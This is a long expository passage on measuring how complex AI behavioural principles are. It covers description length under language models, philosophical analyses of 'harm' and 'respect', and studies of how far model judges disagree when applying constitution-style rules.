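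Researchers often describe a text's predictability by its *perplexity*, which is 2 raised to the average number of bits per token. A text of 20 tokens and 60 bits averages 3 bits per token, so its perplexity is 8, the same as if the model had assigned equal probability to eight possible tokens at each step. Because perplexity depends on the average number of bits per token, not the total, a long text can have a low perplexity and a large description length.

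For example, "Is this hate speech?" has 4 words and takes 25 bits, about 6.3 bits per word. The spelled-out definition has 30 words and takes 120 bits, or 4.0 bits per word. The per-word perplexity is about 78 for the short question and 16 for the definition. Choosing the text with the lowest perplexity would therefore favor the definition, although it takes 95 more bits. Madras and colleagues call their method perplexity regularization, but their formula uses the total description length.

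Rinberg and colleagues observed the same effect when they asked Claude Opus to rewrite its solutions to mathematical problems as concisely as possible. The rewrites were about a quarter as long but took about half as many bits. They needed more bits per character because Opus had removed predictable phrases such as "Therefore". Cutting filler from a principle set will therefore reduce its length in bits by a smaller proportion than its word count.

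A code that gives each paraphrase its own codeword wastes bits, and PAC-Bayes bounds can recover some of them. If k prompts work equally well and the system picks one of them at random for each case, the bound uses their average length minus log₂ k. With 16 equally good wordings of a principle, the saving is 4 bits. Madras and colleagues derive this term but set k to 1 in their experiment.

### How the length depends on the model

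Each language model is a different code, so two models can give different lengths for the same text. In *Information Capacity*, Yuan, Shao and Li (2025) measured 56 models on the same collections of text. On a mixture of books, web pages, code and academic papers, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters ranged from 2.82 bits per token, for Llama-3.1-8B, to 3.16, for InternLM2.5-7B. Model size makes a larger difference. In the Qwen3 series, the average fell from 3.59 bits per token with 0.6 billion parameters to 2.75 with 14 billion.

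Bits per token can mislead when the tokenizers differ. In Yuan and colleagues' data, Llama-3.1-8B needed 2.82 bits per token and Qwen3-8B needed 2.87, but Qwen3's tokens covered slightly more text. Per byte, Llama-3.1-8B needed 0.687 bits and Qwen3-8B needed 0.679, which reverses the order. Comparing total bits for the whole text avoids this problem.

Training a model to be a chat assistant makes it worse at predicting ordinary text, so the version from before that training usually yields shorter lengths. The *temperature* setting, which controls how strongly a model favors its most likely tokens, can also affect the length. Lowering it from 1 to 0.7 raised Qwen3-8B's average from 2.87 to 3.17 bits, because the bits added for unexpected tokens outweighed those saved on expected ones.

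Training a language model on a subject can roughly halve the measured length of text about it. Rinberg and colleagues sorted chatbot conversations by topic and trained a separate version of a language model on each topic. The original model compressed new conversations about philosophy and ethics to 19% of their length under a uniform code over its vocabulary. The version trained on that topic compressed them to 9%, and versions trained on other topics compressed them to 14% on average. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, these are roughly 2.8, 1.4 and 2.1 bits per token.

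The assumed rate of 3 bits per token is therefore realistic for long texts but probably too low for a short principle with no preceding text. If each word and question mark is one token, "Does this input contain hate speech?" took 8.2 bits per token with no preceding text and 5.6 after the short note. At 8 bits per token, the twenty-token principle would take 160 bits, and its margin with 500 cases would be 0.34 instead of 0.21. The exception about history comes at the end of a sentence, where a model has more context, so its rate could be above or below 6.3 bits per token, the threshold for whether the exception is worth writing.

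A model's training data can also break the guarantee. Suppose a team writes principles from 500 cases and publishes them. A model trained a year later on text that includes the principles assigns them a very short length. The team can't use that model to recalculate the margin on the same 500 cases, because the model's code depends on the verdicts through the published text. The team needs a model whose training ended before anyone wrote principles from those cases.

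### Length in the preceding text

The handwritten question about hate speech took 57 bits after an empty text and 39 after the short note, so the note made the question about 300,000 times more probable. The preceding text can also change which of two sets is shorter. Suppose that under some model, Set A takes 50 bits and Set B takes 65. If the heading "Rules about weapons" comes first, Set B might become 20 bits shorter, at 45, while Set A stays at 50.

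At the extreme, the preceding text could contain the whole ten-page policy the team wants to measure, followed by an instruction to repeat it. The model would then predict nearly every token correctly, so the policy would take only a few bits. As with the one-bit codeword, the guarantee would hold only if the team chose this text before seeing the verdicts.

The learned text in Madras and colleagues' experiment is a milder case. It begins "Create a hate speech classification rubric" and mentions slurs, dehumanizing language, the speaker's intent, the target group, and the difference between hate speech and strong criticism. At 3 bits per word, the text would take 270 bits, more than six times the 42 bits of the question that follows it, but those 270 bits don't count toward the question's length. Leaving them out is legitimate if the text comes from separate cases, and the paper's theorem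 requires this by counting only cases that weren't used to choose the preceding text. But Madras and colleagues don't state that they kept the cases separate in the experiment, so the limit of 0.695 in the last row of the table is less certain than the limits for the empty text and the short note.

A team that has used its cases to choose the preceding text can count that text as part of the description. If it picked one of three texts fixed in advance, the choice adds log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If it wrote the text freely, it has to add the text's length under a code fixed before it saw the cases. For the learned text, this would raise the total from 42 bits to about 312.

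The team can instead divide its cases, but then the preceding text has to shorten the principle enough to make up for the smaller sample. If it uses 250 of its 500 cases to learn the text and the other 250 to calculate the margin, with δ = 0.05, the text has to reduce a 60-bit principle to less than 28 bits before the margin improves.

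## What words such as "harm" and "respect" leave out of the count

Text that a language model reads beforehand can make a principle shorter without making it simpler, and so can words that the author and the interpreter already share. When advised to choose the simplest explanation that fits the facts, the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein joked that it is "The lady down the street is a witch; she did it." That sentence is short because it relies on what the reader already understands by "witch".

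Heinlein's sentence has 11 words, one more than Set A, and it fits any event. In his essay *Occam's razor* (not Blumer and colleagues' paper of the same title), Eliezer Yudkowsky explains that a speaker uses labels for concepts the listener already has, so most of the complexity is in the listener's head. Shortening the whole sentence to "Fnord!" would not simplify the explanation, because the speaker would first have to explain what "Fnord!" means. "Witch" is also a label for some extraordinary claims, but everybody learned its meaning long ago.

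In Yudkowsky's other example, the Norse could explain lightning in a few words as the act of a powerful, angry being, because people have anger built in. Maxwell's equations, the physical laws of electricity and magnetism, take much longer to explain to a person. But a program that simulates the equations is far easier to write than one that simulates an angry mind, so the shorter explanation in English is the longer one in a programming language. This is consistent with the invariance theorem. If English with a human reader counted as a programming language, a translator for it would have to contain everything the reader knows about anger, which would make the theorem's constant enormous.

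Vocabulary also reflects what people often talk about. *Occam's Razor, Complexity of Verbal Descriptions, and Core Concepts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares two explanations of a shipwreck, a storm and a green scaly sea-dragon with three horns. The storm is shorter to describe because storms are common enough to have a name. In a place where such dragons were common, people might call them "blicks", and "a blick destroyed the ship" would be as short as our description of the storm.

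Blaming a witch for the sequence 0101010101 has a second fault, which "harm" doesn't share. It doesn't shorten the description, because the speaker still has to add that she made the sequence come out as 0101010101. In a two-part description, the first part gets longer and the second stays the same. "Do not help anyone harm others" does shorten the second part if the interpreter uses "harm" as the team does, because the interpreter can then work out most of the verdicts. But the rule's six words are only a small part of what the interpreter needs to do this. The interpreter's existing knowledge is also why "Is this hate speech?" could take as few as 25 bits.

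### Thick and thin terms

Many such words in principles are *thick terms*, which both describe and evaluate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* traces the label to Bernard Williams's 1985 book *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*. Williams described such concepts as both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world". For example, calling an act selfish normally gives a reason against it, but the word applies only if the person put their own interests ahead of other people's to a significant degree.

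*Thin terms*, such as "good", "wrong" and "ought", express an evaluation but describe little or nothing. "Do not be cruel" and "Do not do wrong" are both four words long, but the first gives the interpreter a much better idea of which acts it covers.

"Respectful" is a thick term, but philosophers don't always classify "harm" as one. A person can say that an operation harmed some healthy tissue and still approve of the operation, which suggests that "harm" can simply describe a loss. In other uses, it clearly expresses condemnation. The encyclopedia lists "painful", a similar word, among the plausibly descriptive terms.

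A team that replaced every thick term with a neutral one would still rely on knowledge that its count omits. "Weapons", in Set B, is mainly descriptive, but an interpreter has to know that a rifle is a weapon and that a bread knife usually isn't, though it might become one in a fight.

### Worse off than otherwise

Lawmakers rely on "harm" as heavily as people who write principles do. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) found more than 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the European Union's proposed AI Act and noted that people consulted about the law had asked for a definition.

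The best-known definition is the *counterfactual comparative account*. As *What it means for an event to harm* states it, an event harms a person if and only if the person would have been better off in some respect without it. Set A's first rule then becomes "Do not help anyone leave another person worse off than they would otherwise have been", which has 15 words instead of 6.

In *Doing Away with Harm* (2012), Ben Bradley argued that this account fails in two kinds of case. The first is *preemption*, in which one cause acts before another can. In his example, Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so he would have been no better off without the heart attack. The account therefore implies that the heart attack did not harm him.

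Beckers and colleagues avoid this result by using a formal definition of causation. They represent the events with variables that are either true or false. H means that Batman has a heart attack and C that the cannonball hits him. S means that the heart attack kills him, K that the cannonball kills him, and D that he dies. The variables are related as follows:

S = H

K = C and not S

D = S or K

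If we remove only the heart attack, S becomes false, K becomes true, and Batman still dies. But the formal definition also lets us hold some variables at their actual values. K was false, because Batman was already dead when the cannonball arrived. If we hold K false and remove the heart attack, he lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death, and since he would rather be alive, it harmed him.

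An assistant could face a similar case if a user who wants help emptying a neighbour's bank account points out that another thief is about to do it anyway. To exclude this excuse, the rule needs a clause such as "ignoring any other threat that would have had the same effect", which brings it to 26 words.

The words "the same effect" leave unstated a disputed choice about how to treat threats that would have had a worse effect. In another of Beckers and colleagues' examples, a self-driving car is about to hit a stationary car and steers into a safety fence instead, injuring its passenger, Bob. They give his injury a value of 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the more severe injury from a collision and 1 is no injury. Their definition counts steering into the fence as harm, but not as *strict harm*, because the only alternative in the car's program was to do nothing, which would have been worse for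 Bob.

Bob argues that the car could have alerted him and that he would have swerved to safety. If alerting him counts as a third option, and he is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. Whether the car harmed him therefore depends on which options the interpreter considers, and a rule against "harm" doesn't list them.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, object that this definition is too permissive, because an action can cause a bad outcome without being harmful. Their own definition gives nearly the same results for strict harm but can differ considerably for harm in the wider sense. Hanna, in *Harm: Omission, Preemption, Freedom*, tries to defend the original comparison against both of Bradley's problems, but *Harm: The counterfactual comparative account* argues that the defense fails.

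### Failing to benefit

Bradley also objects that the definition treats a failure to help as harm. In his example, Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the definition implies that Batman harmed him, which few people would accept.

Beckers and colleagues also require the outcome to be worse for the person than a *default*, a level of well-being that the definition takes as given. They show that cases with the same causal structure can have different defaults.

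| Case | Default outcome | Harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Batman keeps the golf clubs | Robin gets no clubs | No |
| Batman keeps the clubs, but Robin is his caddy and has received a set every season | Robin gets clubs | Yes |
| Batman leaves no tip in the United States | The waiter gets a tip | Yes |
| Batman leaves no tip in a European country where waiters don't expect one | The waiter gets no tip | No |

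They give no general rule for choosing the default, and they see this flexibility as an advantage because it shows what people disagree about. For example, two people may agree on all the facts about a doctor who ends the life of a patient in great pain, but disagree about whether the doctor harms the patient only because they choose different defaults. The default can also depend on the context, so a full definition would need a function that assigns a default to every situation.

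A clause such as "and than they were entitled to expect" could serve as the rule's default. The rule would then be 33 words long, but to apply the new clause, the interpreter would already have to know customs about tipping, employment, friendship and much else.

Some philosophers fix the comparison instead. Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, takes inaction as the baseline, so an act harms a person if they end up worse off than if nothing had been done to them. This avoids a list of customs, but presumably implies that leaving an American waiter no tip doesn't harm them. Richens and colleagues compare an action with a default action, such as following clinical guidelines. Beckers and colleagues object that a doctor who follows the guidelines still harms the patient if the prescribed drug causes a rare, severe allergic reaction. A simpler baseline shortens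 the definition but changes which acts count as harm.

Comparison with a baseline may not fully define harm, whichever baseline is chosen. In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh argues that some harms consist in losing well-being and others in being in a bad state, so a complete account must include both.

### Consent and risk

Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Others* (1984) distinguishes harm as a setback to someone's interests from harm as a wrong done to them. When deciding what the criminal law may prohibit, Feinberg counts only setbacks that are also wrongs, and holds that an act does not wrong someone who freely consented to it. A boxer who loses a fight and a person who regrets a tattoo are both worse off, but if they freely consented, neither was harmed in this sense. On this reading, "harm" is an openly evaluative word, because the interpreter has to know what counts as a wrong.

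Adding "unless that person freely consented" brings the rule to 38 words. "Freely" has to exclude consent given under threat or because of a lie, and perhaps consent from a child or somebody very drunk. The clause is a choice as well as a clarification, because an author who objects to helping people injure themselves, even when they consent, would leave it out.

Risk needs a further clause because an AI system has to respond before anyone knows what will happen. John Stuart Mill's harm principle allows society to use power over people against their will only "to prevent harm to others". Tahzib's restatement in *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle* covers choices that "harm or risk harming others". The addition matters in the case of the allergic reaction, where the doctor caused harm but may have taken a reasonable risk. A drunk driver who gets home safely has taken an unreasonable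 risk without causing harm.

A ban on all risk would prevent an assistant from recommending a bread knife. The rule therefore has to say how likely and how serious a bad outcome must be, and perhaps how to weigh it against the benefits. The word "unreasonable" leaves all of that to the interpreter. The rule now has 45 words:

"Do not help anyone leave, or run an unreasonable risk of leaving, another person worse off than they would otherwise have been and than they were entitled to expect, ignoring any other threat that would have had the same effect, unless that person freely consented."

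If each word is one token of 3 bits, the original rule takes 18 bits and this one takes 135. With 500 cases and δ = 0.05, the margin in the length guarantee grows from 0.12 to 0.31. The extra 117 bits would not change the verdicts of an interpreter that already understood "harm" in this way.

The expansion is still incomplete, because "unreasonable", "worse off", "entitled" and "freely" all require judgments of value. For "worse off", Beckers and colleagues give every outcome a number between 0 and 1, which somebody has to supply. They normally base the numbers on the affected person's own preferences, but suggest that a parent's preferences may be more suitable when judging whether refusing a child ice cream harms the child.

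Bradley concluded that the notion of harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" that philosophers should replace with better-behaved notions. Johansson and Risberg (2022), in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, agree that the leading accounts face serious counterexamples but believe a good, simple analysis is available. The dispute affects how long an expansion has to be. If Bradley is right, an author who wants to match ordinary usage has to describe the whole jumble. A tidier substitute would be shorter but would sometimes conflict with the judgments the author wants to reproduce.

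### Two kinds of respect

Set A's second rule, "Treat people with respect", is ambiguous. In *Two Kinds of Respect* (1977), Stephen Darwall distinguished *recognition respect* from *appraisal respect*. Recognition respect for people means giving proper weight, when deciding what to do, to the fact that they are persons. Appraisal respect is a high opinion of someone's character or achievements, and people can deserve more or less of it.

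The rule presumably requires recognition respect, since an assistant that had to admire everyone would have to praise fraudsters and bad essays. With that meaning written out, the rule becomes "When deciding how to treat people, give proper weight to the fact that they are persons", which has 16 words instead of 4. "Proper" is also evaluative. The new wording also doesn't settle whether an assistant shows respect by telling a grieving user an unwelcome truth or by waiting until the user asks.

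With both expansions, Set A has 61 words and Set B has 13, so which set is shorter can depend on which words the author chooses to define. This doesn't prove that Set B is simpler, because nobody has expanded "weapons" or "history".

Definitions of other thick terms often lead back to "respect". The philosopher Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that anyone who accepts that an act causes offence by indicating a lack of respect must also accept that it is rude. This gives a short definition of "rude", but an author who uses it can't then define "respect" as avoiding rudeness, because an interpreter who knew neither word would learn nothing from the two definitions. Every chain of definitions has to end in words that the interpreter understands without a definition.

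### Whether the evaluation can be removed

The chain could in principle end in neutral words about injuries, money, promises and what people said, but John McDowell argued in 1981 that it may not be able to. Most philosophers accept that two acts cannot differ in value unless they differ in some other respect, a relation called *supervenience*. In a passage quoted in Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context*, McDowell points out that even so, there may be no way to say in neutral language what the things a value term applies to have in common, however many we list. A person may need to understand the value term itself to continue the list correctly.

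McDowell supports this by imagining an outsider, such as someone who does not understand the sexual morality behind the word "chaste", the example used in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*. If "chaste" were a neutral description with an attitude attached, the outsider could learn the description and predict what the community would call chaste. McDowell thinks a complete outsider couldn't do this in new cases. Williams agreed, and held that even an anthropologist has to imagine the community's point of view from the inside. R. M. Hare replied that an outsider could make predictions by noticing how new cases resemble old ones.

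Philosophers call McDowell's possibility *shapelessness*. If "harm" is shapeless, any correct expansion will contain at least one evaluative word, so the four left in the 45-word rule aren't a sign of poor drafting. Thinner words such as "good" and "wrong" would not help. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, shows that McDowell's remarks are about evaluation in general, so they apply to these words as well as to "cruel".

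The case for shapelessness is weaker than its popularity suggests. Väyrynen found no direct argument for it in the literature, and reports that the strongest conclusion anyone had explicitly defended was that it may be true for all we know. He also argues that shapelessness isn't limited to values. Perhaps nobody can say what all pains or all beliefs have in common without using psychological words. If so, "weapon" might be as hard to define as "harm".

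Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue for the opposite view in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). People learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. If the examples had nothing in common, Jackson and colleagues say, there would be nothing to learn, so a pattern must exist. They also argue that words apply to things because of how those things are, and that the things a moral word covers must therefore share some natural similarity. Tsu (2013) disputes this second argument in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*.

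A follower of McDowell can accept that learners pick up a pattern but deny that the pattern is neutral. On this view, children learn "cruel" by coming to share their community's reactions, and the feature the examples share is their cruelty. Learners' success therefore doesn't settle the dispute. Better evidence would be an outsider who reliably predicted how a community uses a thick term without adopting the community's values, even in imagination.

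The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) describes a related argument by Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge. They argue that people can judge new situations reliably only if a finite number of considerations serve as reasons and a finite number of other facts strengthen or cancel those reasons in regular ways. Critics reply that people gain knowledge in other areas without principles, or that moral skill is less reliable in wholly unfamiliar situations than the argument assumes.

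### Short analyses with blanks in them

Some philosophers accept that thick terms have an analysis but leave part of it unspecified. In Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka's proposal, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, calling a distribution "just" means saying that it is good and that certain properties, which the word doesn't specify, make any distribution that has them good. An interpreter deciding whether a particular tax is just still has to find out which properties those are, and Elstein and Hurka hold that this requires a value judgment. A word with a short analysis can therefore need a very long description of what it applies to.

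The analysis of "courageous" includes accepting a "risk of harm", so an author who expanded "courageous" this way would also have to expand "harm".

Hedged principles are short for a similar reason. Richard Holton suggests reading "Lying is wrong" as "If an act is a lie, and that's it, then it is wrong", where "that's it" means that no other principle overrides this one in that case. Mark Lance and Margaret Little say that lying is wrong under normal conditions, which excludes, for example, a game in which deception is part of the fun. Either hedge takes only a few bits to encode with a language model, but a list of the exceptions it stands for could fill pages.

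### How long a finite pattern can be

If McDowell is right about "harm", no rule written in a code without evaluative words can pick out harm in all possible cases by what those cases have in common, however many clauses the rule has. If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, some finite rule in that code can. But their argument puts no limit on the rule's length, and the neutral pattern might be too complicated for anyone to state.

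In practice, the difference between no pattern and a very long one may not matter much. An assistant receives requests of limited length, so a table could in principle give the right verdict on each of them whether or not "harm" has a pattern. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible requests of exactly 100 tokens, so even at one bit per verdict the table would be finite but too large to use. Supervenience implies a similar table, which lists the moral status of every combination of facts, but neither side regards it as a principle. The encyclopedia's entry on particularism calls such generalizations "massively disjunctive", meaning that they join a huge number of alternatives with "or", and adds that they explain nothing.

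A pattern in our moral judgments could be much shorter than a table of every verdict. Jackson, Pettit and Smith describe how new facts can reverse a judgment several times. Breaking a promise seems wrong, then right when we learn that it saved a life, then wrong again when we learn that it cost many more lives. If ten such facts always overrode each other in a fixed order, a list of ten lines would be enough. But if every combination of the ten needed its own verdict, the table would have 2^10, or 1,024, entries.

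Some facts seem to interact. The particularism entry gives the example of a funny remark, whose humour can be a reason to make it, especially if the mood is too sombre, but may be no reason at all if the remark is also offensive. Some *particularists*, who doubt that morality depends on principles, hold that no finite statement can capture how reasons combine. Selim Berker objects that this makes it hard to understand what it means for a fact to "count in favour" of an action.

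Interactions between facts can make a pattern extremely long. Suppose whether something is harm depends on 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the person consented and whether they were a child. These facts have 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations. A pattern labels each combination as harm or not harm, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible patterns, and under any code almost all of them take about a million bits. The real pattern may be one of the few short ones.

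The argument from learning shows only that a pattern learned from few examples is short for somebody who already has a human mind and a culture. It could still be very long for an interpreter without them. A child who hears 1,000 yes-or-no verdicts about harm gets at most 1,000 bits from them. If the pattern takes a million bits in neutral language, the child must get most of it from elsewhere, such as inherited emotions, other words, or people's explanations of why something was wrong.

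Such a description might exist in a language model without anyone being able to read it. If a model's verdicts on harm matched those of competent speakers in every case, its finite file and the program that runs it would be a finite description of the word's use. Chinchilla's 140 gigabytes of parameters come to about 1.1 trillion bits, although most of them presumably have little to do with harm. Whether a team should add any of those bits to the length of its principles is a separate question. A follower of McDowell could point out that the model learned from text by people who already cared about harm, and that its parameters are not an explanation, in neutral terms, of what the harmful cases have in common.

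## How far readers of the same principle disagree

Two readers who disagree about whether leaving no tip harms a waiter will also disagree about whether "Do not help anyone harm others" forbids helping someone leave no tip. In effect they apply different rules, even though the text has a single description length.

The philosophical disputes over "harm" and "respect" make it likely that readers of the same principle will disagree, but don't show how often. Several research groups have measured this disagreement by giving language models the same principles and cases.

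### Entropy across five readers

Suppose five readers judge whether a reply complies with a principle. The entropy formula that legal scholars apply to the words of a statute can also measure how divided these readers are. If a share p of them answer "yes", the entropy of their verdicts is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and it is 0 when they all agree.

| Verdicts | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|
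| 5 to 0 | 0 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.72 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.97 |

Entropy is roughly the average number of bits needed to record a randomly chosen reader's verdict for somebody who already knows how the group split. It is 0 if all five readers agree. The maximum is 1 bit, for an even split, which five readers can't produce.

Researchers usually average the entropy over many cases, which hides how the disagreement is spread across them. An average of 0.29 over ten cases could come from four cases split 4 to 1 or three cases split 3 to 2, with the rest unanimous. Entropy also doesn't measure whether the verdicts are correct, so five readers who all return the wrong verdict have an entropy of 0.

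### Fifty-six rules and five models

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) used this measure on 56 rules adapted from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023. The original rules compare two answers, as in "Please choose the response that most supports and encourages freedom". The paper rewrites each as a requirement on a single answer, beginning "Your response must". This probably made the rules harder to apply consistently, because readers now have to decide how much is enough, which the text doesn't specify, instead of only judging which answer does better.

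The cases came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT. Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families read each rule together with a user's message and the reply, and answered yes or no. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the cases.

The models disagreed most over Rule 3, which requires a reply to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality, recognition, fair treatment and protection against discrimination". They split on it in 94% of cases, and its average entropy of 0.81 implies that slightly more than half of those splits were 3 to 2. Rule 5, on respecting freedom of thought, expression and religion, was among the least disputed, but the models still split on it in 21% of cases.

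The models may have disagreed about how to judge replies that don't mention equality, rather than about equality itself. If a user asks for a spreadsheet formula and receives only that, a strict reader would say that the reply fails to "clearly recognize" the right, while a lenient reader would say that it complies because it doesn't deny the right. The prompt allowed only yes or no, so a model couldn't answer that the rule doesn't apply. Rule 47, which requires a reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", has the same problem, and the models split on it in 86% of cases.

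He and colleagues then wrote twelve interpretive strategies for the models to follow, based on *Reading Law*, a book on legal interpretation by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner. A narrow strategy is to apply the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at their purpose, and a broad one is to serve the purpose even if that means departing from the words. Another is to treat any list in a rule as complete.

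For Rule 3, the instruction about lists reduced the average entropy from 0.81 to 0.55. The instruction has 33 words, nearly twice the rule's 17, although a team could write it once for all its rules. No strategy worked equally well for every rule. An instruction not to stretch a rule to matters it doesn't cover reduced the entropy of a rule about assumptions from 0.59 to 0.41, but slightly raised that of a rule about human control, from 0.64 to 0.67.

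Even without such instructions, models aren't neutral. When the narrow and broad strategies led to opposite verdicts, all five models matched the broad one more often on average, some by a much wider margin than others.

### Rewriting a rule until its readings agree

In a separate experiment, the same group changed the rules instead of the instructions. They used a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, as every reader, prompting it with each of the twelve strategies in turn.

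Which rules seemed ambiguous also changed with the readers. Rule 3, which had divided the five models in 94% of cases, was among the most stable of the 56 rules when one model read it using different strategies. Rules 2 and 5, among the least disputed between models, were among the five with the highest entropy across strategies. Entropy therefore depends on the readers and cases as well as the text, so a team can't report it as a property of the text alone.

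He and colleagues state their general goal as finding the rule set C that minimises

max D_C(s) + λΩ(C)

Here D_C(s) is the readers' entropy on case s, the maximum is over all cases, and Ω(C) is a penalty with weight λ. They suggest edit distance, description length or readability as the penalty. With description length, the formula would resemble the two-part sum L(H) + L(D | H), with disagreement between readers in place of mistakes.

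The experiment penalised edits instead. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, learned by trial and error to reword rules, and received a reward of

0.8 × (1 − average entropy) + 0.2 × (1 − edit distance)

for each attempt. The edit distance measures how many characters differ between the old and new wordings, on a scale from 0 to 1. This penalty keeps a rule close to the original whatever its length. Deleting half of a rule would be a large edit, for example, but would make the description much shorter.

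The researchers selected the five rules with the highest entropy across the twelve strategies and tested the rewritten versions on 5,000 conversations that the search hadn't used.

| Rule | Original | Rewritten | Words | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, on torture, slavery and cruelty | "discourage and oppose" | "not promote or condone" | 14 → 15 | 0.265 → 0.027 |
| 4, on privacy, reputation and property | "respect" | "not infringe upon" | 15 → 17 | 0.345 → 0.096 |
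| 5, on freedom of thought and religion | "respect" | "not contain any content that violates" | 16 → 21 | 0.317 → 0.051 |
| 42, on threats to humanity | "minimize" | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 8 → 13 | 0.413 → 0.033 |
| 53, on long-term risks | "minimize" | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 8 → 11 | 0.337 → 0.016 |

All five rules became longer, so a team that preferred shorter rules would have kept the more ambiguous version of each. The extra length is small compared with the disagreement it removed. At 3 bits per word, the two words added to Rule 4 take 6 bits. If a randomly chosen strategy decided each of 500 cases, recording the verdicts would take about 125 fewer bits with the new wording.

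However, an author who wants the same strategy for every case needs only log₂ 12, or about 3.6, bits to name it, once the author and the reader share the list of twelve. Leaving out those few bits can therefore cause a large disagreement between readers.

The new wordings also require less. A reply that explains how Roman slavery worked, without condemning it, arguably breaks the original Rule 2 because it doesn't "discourage and oppose" slavery. The same reply complies with the rewritten rule, which only forbids promoting or condoning slavery. (He and colleagues swap the two versions when they discuss Rule 2, but their tables give them in this order.) Similarly, a rule to respect people's privacy might require an assistant to warn a user that a photo shows a stranger's address, but a rule not to infringe on privacy probably wouldn't.

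Seven people scored each rewriting 1 if the meaning was mostly the same, −1 if it had substantially changed and 0 if they were unsure. Most accepted all five rewritings. Rule 2 had the lowest average score, 0.43, compared with 0.71 for Rule 4 and 1.00 for Rules 42 and 53.

Narrowing a duty reduces entropy almost automatically when the cases are ordinary conversations. Few replies in WildChat promote torture, so nearly every reading of the new Rule 2 presumably gives "yes". The rule "Your response must contain at least one word" would have an entropy of 0.

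Another of the group's methods, which did not penalize edits, turned the rule about long-term risks to humanity into a requirement to include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Readers can easily agree on whether a reply contains a song. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes judgments more consistent without guaranteeing that the rule still does what its author intended. Their results for the rewritten rules also come from one model, so they don't show whether five different models would agree on them.

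### Voting on one principle and combining thirty

An interpreter with several principles has to decide what each one implies for a case and then combine the results. Clifford and colleagues measured disagreement at both stages, using six models and three datasets (AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena) in which people chose between two answers.

In the first stage, all six models voted on which answer each principle favored, or marked the principle as not applicable. Two different models agreed 82.8% of the time on whether a principle applied. When both marked it as applicable, they chose the same answer about 72% of the time. When a single model repeated the task, it made the same choice as before only 80.5% of the time, even at temperature 0, which is supposed to make a model's output repeatable.

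Most of the disagreement appears even between repeated runs of one model. Those runs disagreed on about 20% of votes and different models on about 28%, so switching models added only about 8 percentage points. Clifford and colleagues reasonably treat those 8 points as evidence that models interpret the same words differently. The other 20 look more like instability in close cases. The prompt may have contributed by telling models to be decisive and to abstain only if a rule truly couldn't apply.

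Agreement also depended on the models' abilities. GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3.1 agreed on 79.9% of votes, almost as often as one model agreed with itself. Pairs that included GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six, agreed on only 65–67%. Some disagreement is error by one reader. For example, "Use fewer than 200 words" is unambiguous, but a model that can't count words reliably will still disagree with one that can.

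The extended method, which writes longer principles with more exceptions, raised agreement on votes only to 73.0%, and agreement on whether a principle applied fell to 80.9%. An "unless" clause can settle some cases, but it also adds a condition that readers may interpret differently.

For the second stage, Clifford and colleagues compared two procedures for applying the same 30 principles. Either a language model read the whole list and chose the better answer, or a program counted the votes on the individual principles and followed the majority. The two procedures gave the same answer in 73.4% of cases, and in 78.4% with the principles from the extended method. Both procedures used the same text, so the text couldn't have determined the answer in the cases where they differed.

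Agreement between the methods was also a poor guide to whether they matched people's choices. The language model matched 64.5% of those choices and the majority vote matched 60.7%. The methods disagreed in 26.6% of cases, and because there were only two possible answers, exactly one method matched the person in each of those cases. Both therefore matched in (64.5 + 60.7 − 26.6) / 2 = 49.3% of cases, and neither matched in 24.1%. When the two methods agreed, they chose the answer the person had rejected about a third of the time.

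The same calculation is more encouraging for the extended method's principles. Both methods matched the person in about 54% of cases and neither did in 24%, so the additional agreement came from cases where both were right. These are rough estimates because the agreement rates are uncertain by about four percentage points.

### Discretion

Legal theorists use the word *discretion* for a judge's freedom to decide where the law doesn't settle a case. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, extend the idea to the people and models who judge AI systems' answers. They distinguish three situations that can arise when a list of principles is applied to a pair of answers:

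- consensus, in which at least one principle favors an answer and none favors the other;
- conflict, in which two principles favor different answers;
- indifference, in which no principle favors either answer.

For example, if a user feels ill, the annotator may have to choose between "Take an aspirin", which may be more helpful, and "See a doctor", which refers the user to an expert.

Buyl and colleagues tested 21 principles on two collections of people's choices about safety, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, with GPT-4o deciding which answer each principle favored. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of the pairs of answers. People's choices in these conflicts imply a ranking of the principles. On HH-RLHF, rejecting conspiracy theories and avoiding racism ranked near the top, and being helpful and protecting free speech near the bottom. Compared with people's ranking, GPT-4o reversed the order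 of roughly 35% of the pairs of principles, Claude 3.5 Sonnet roughly 37%, and DeepSeek-V3 about 53%.

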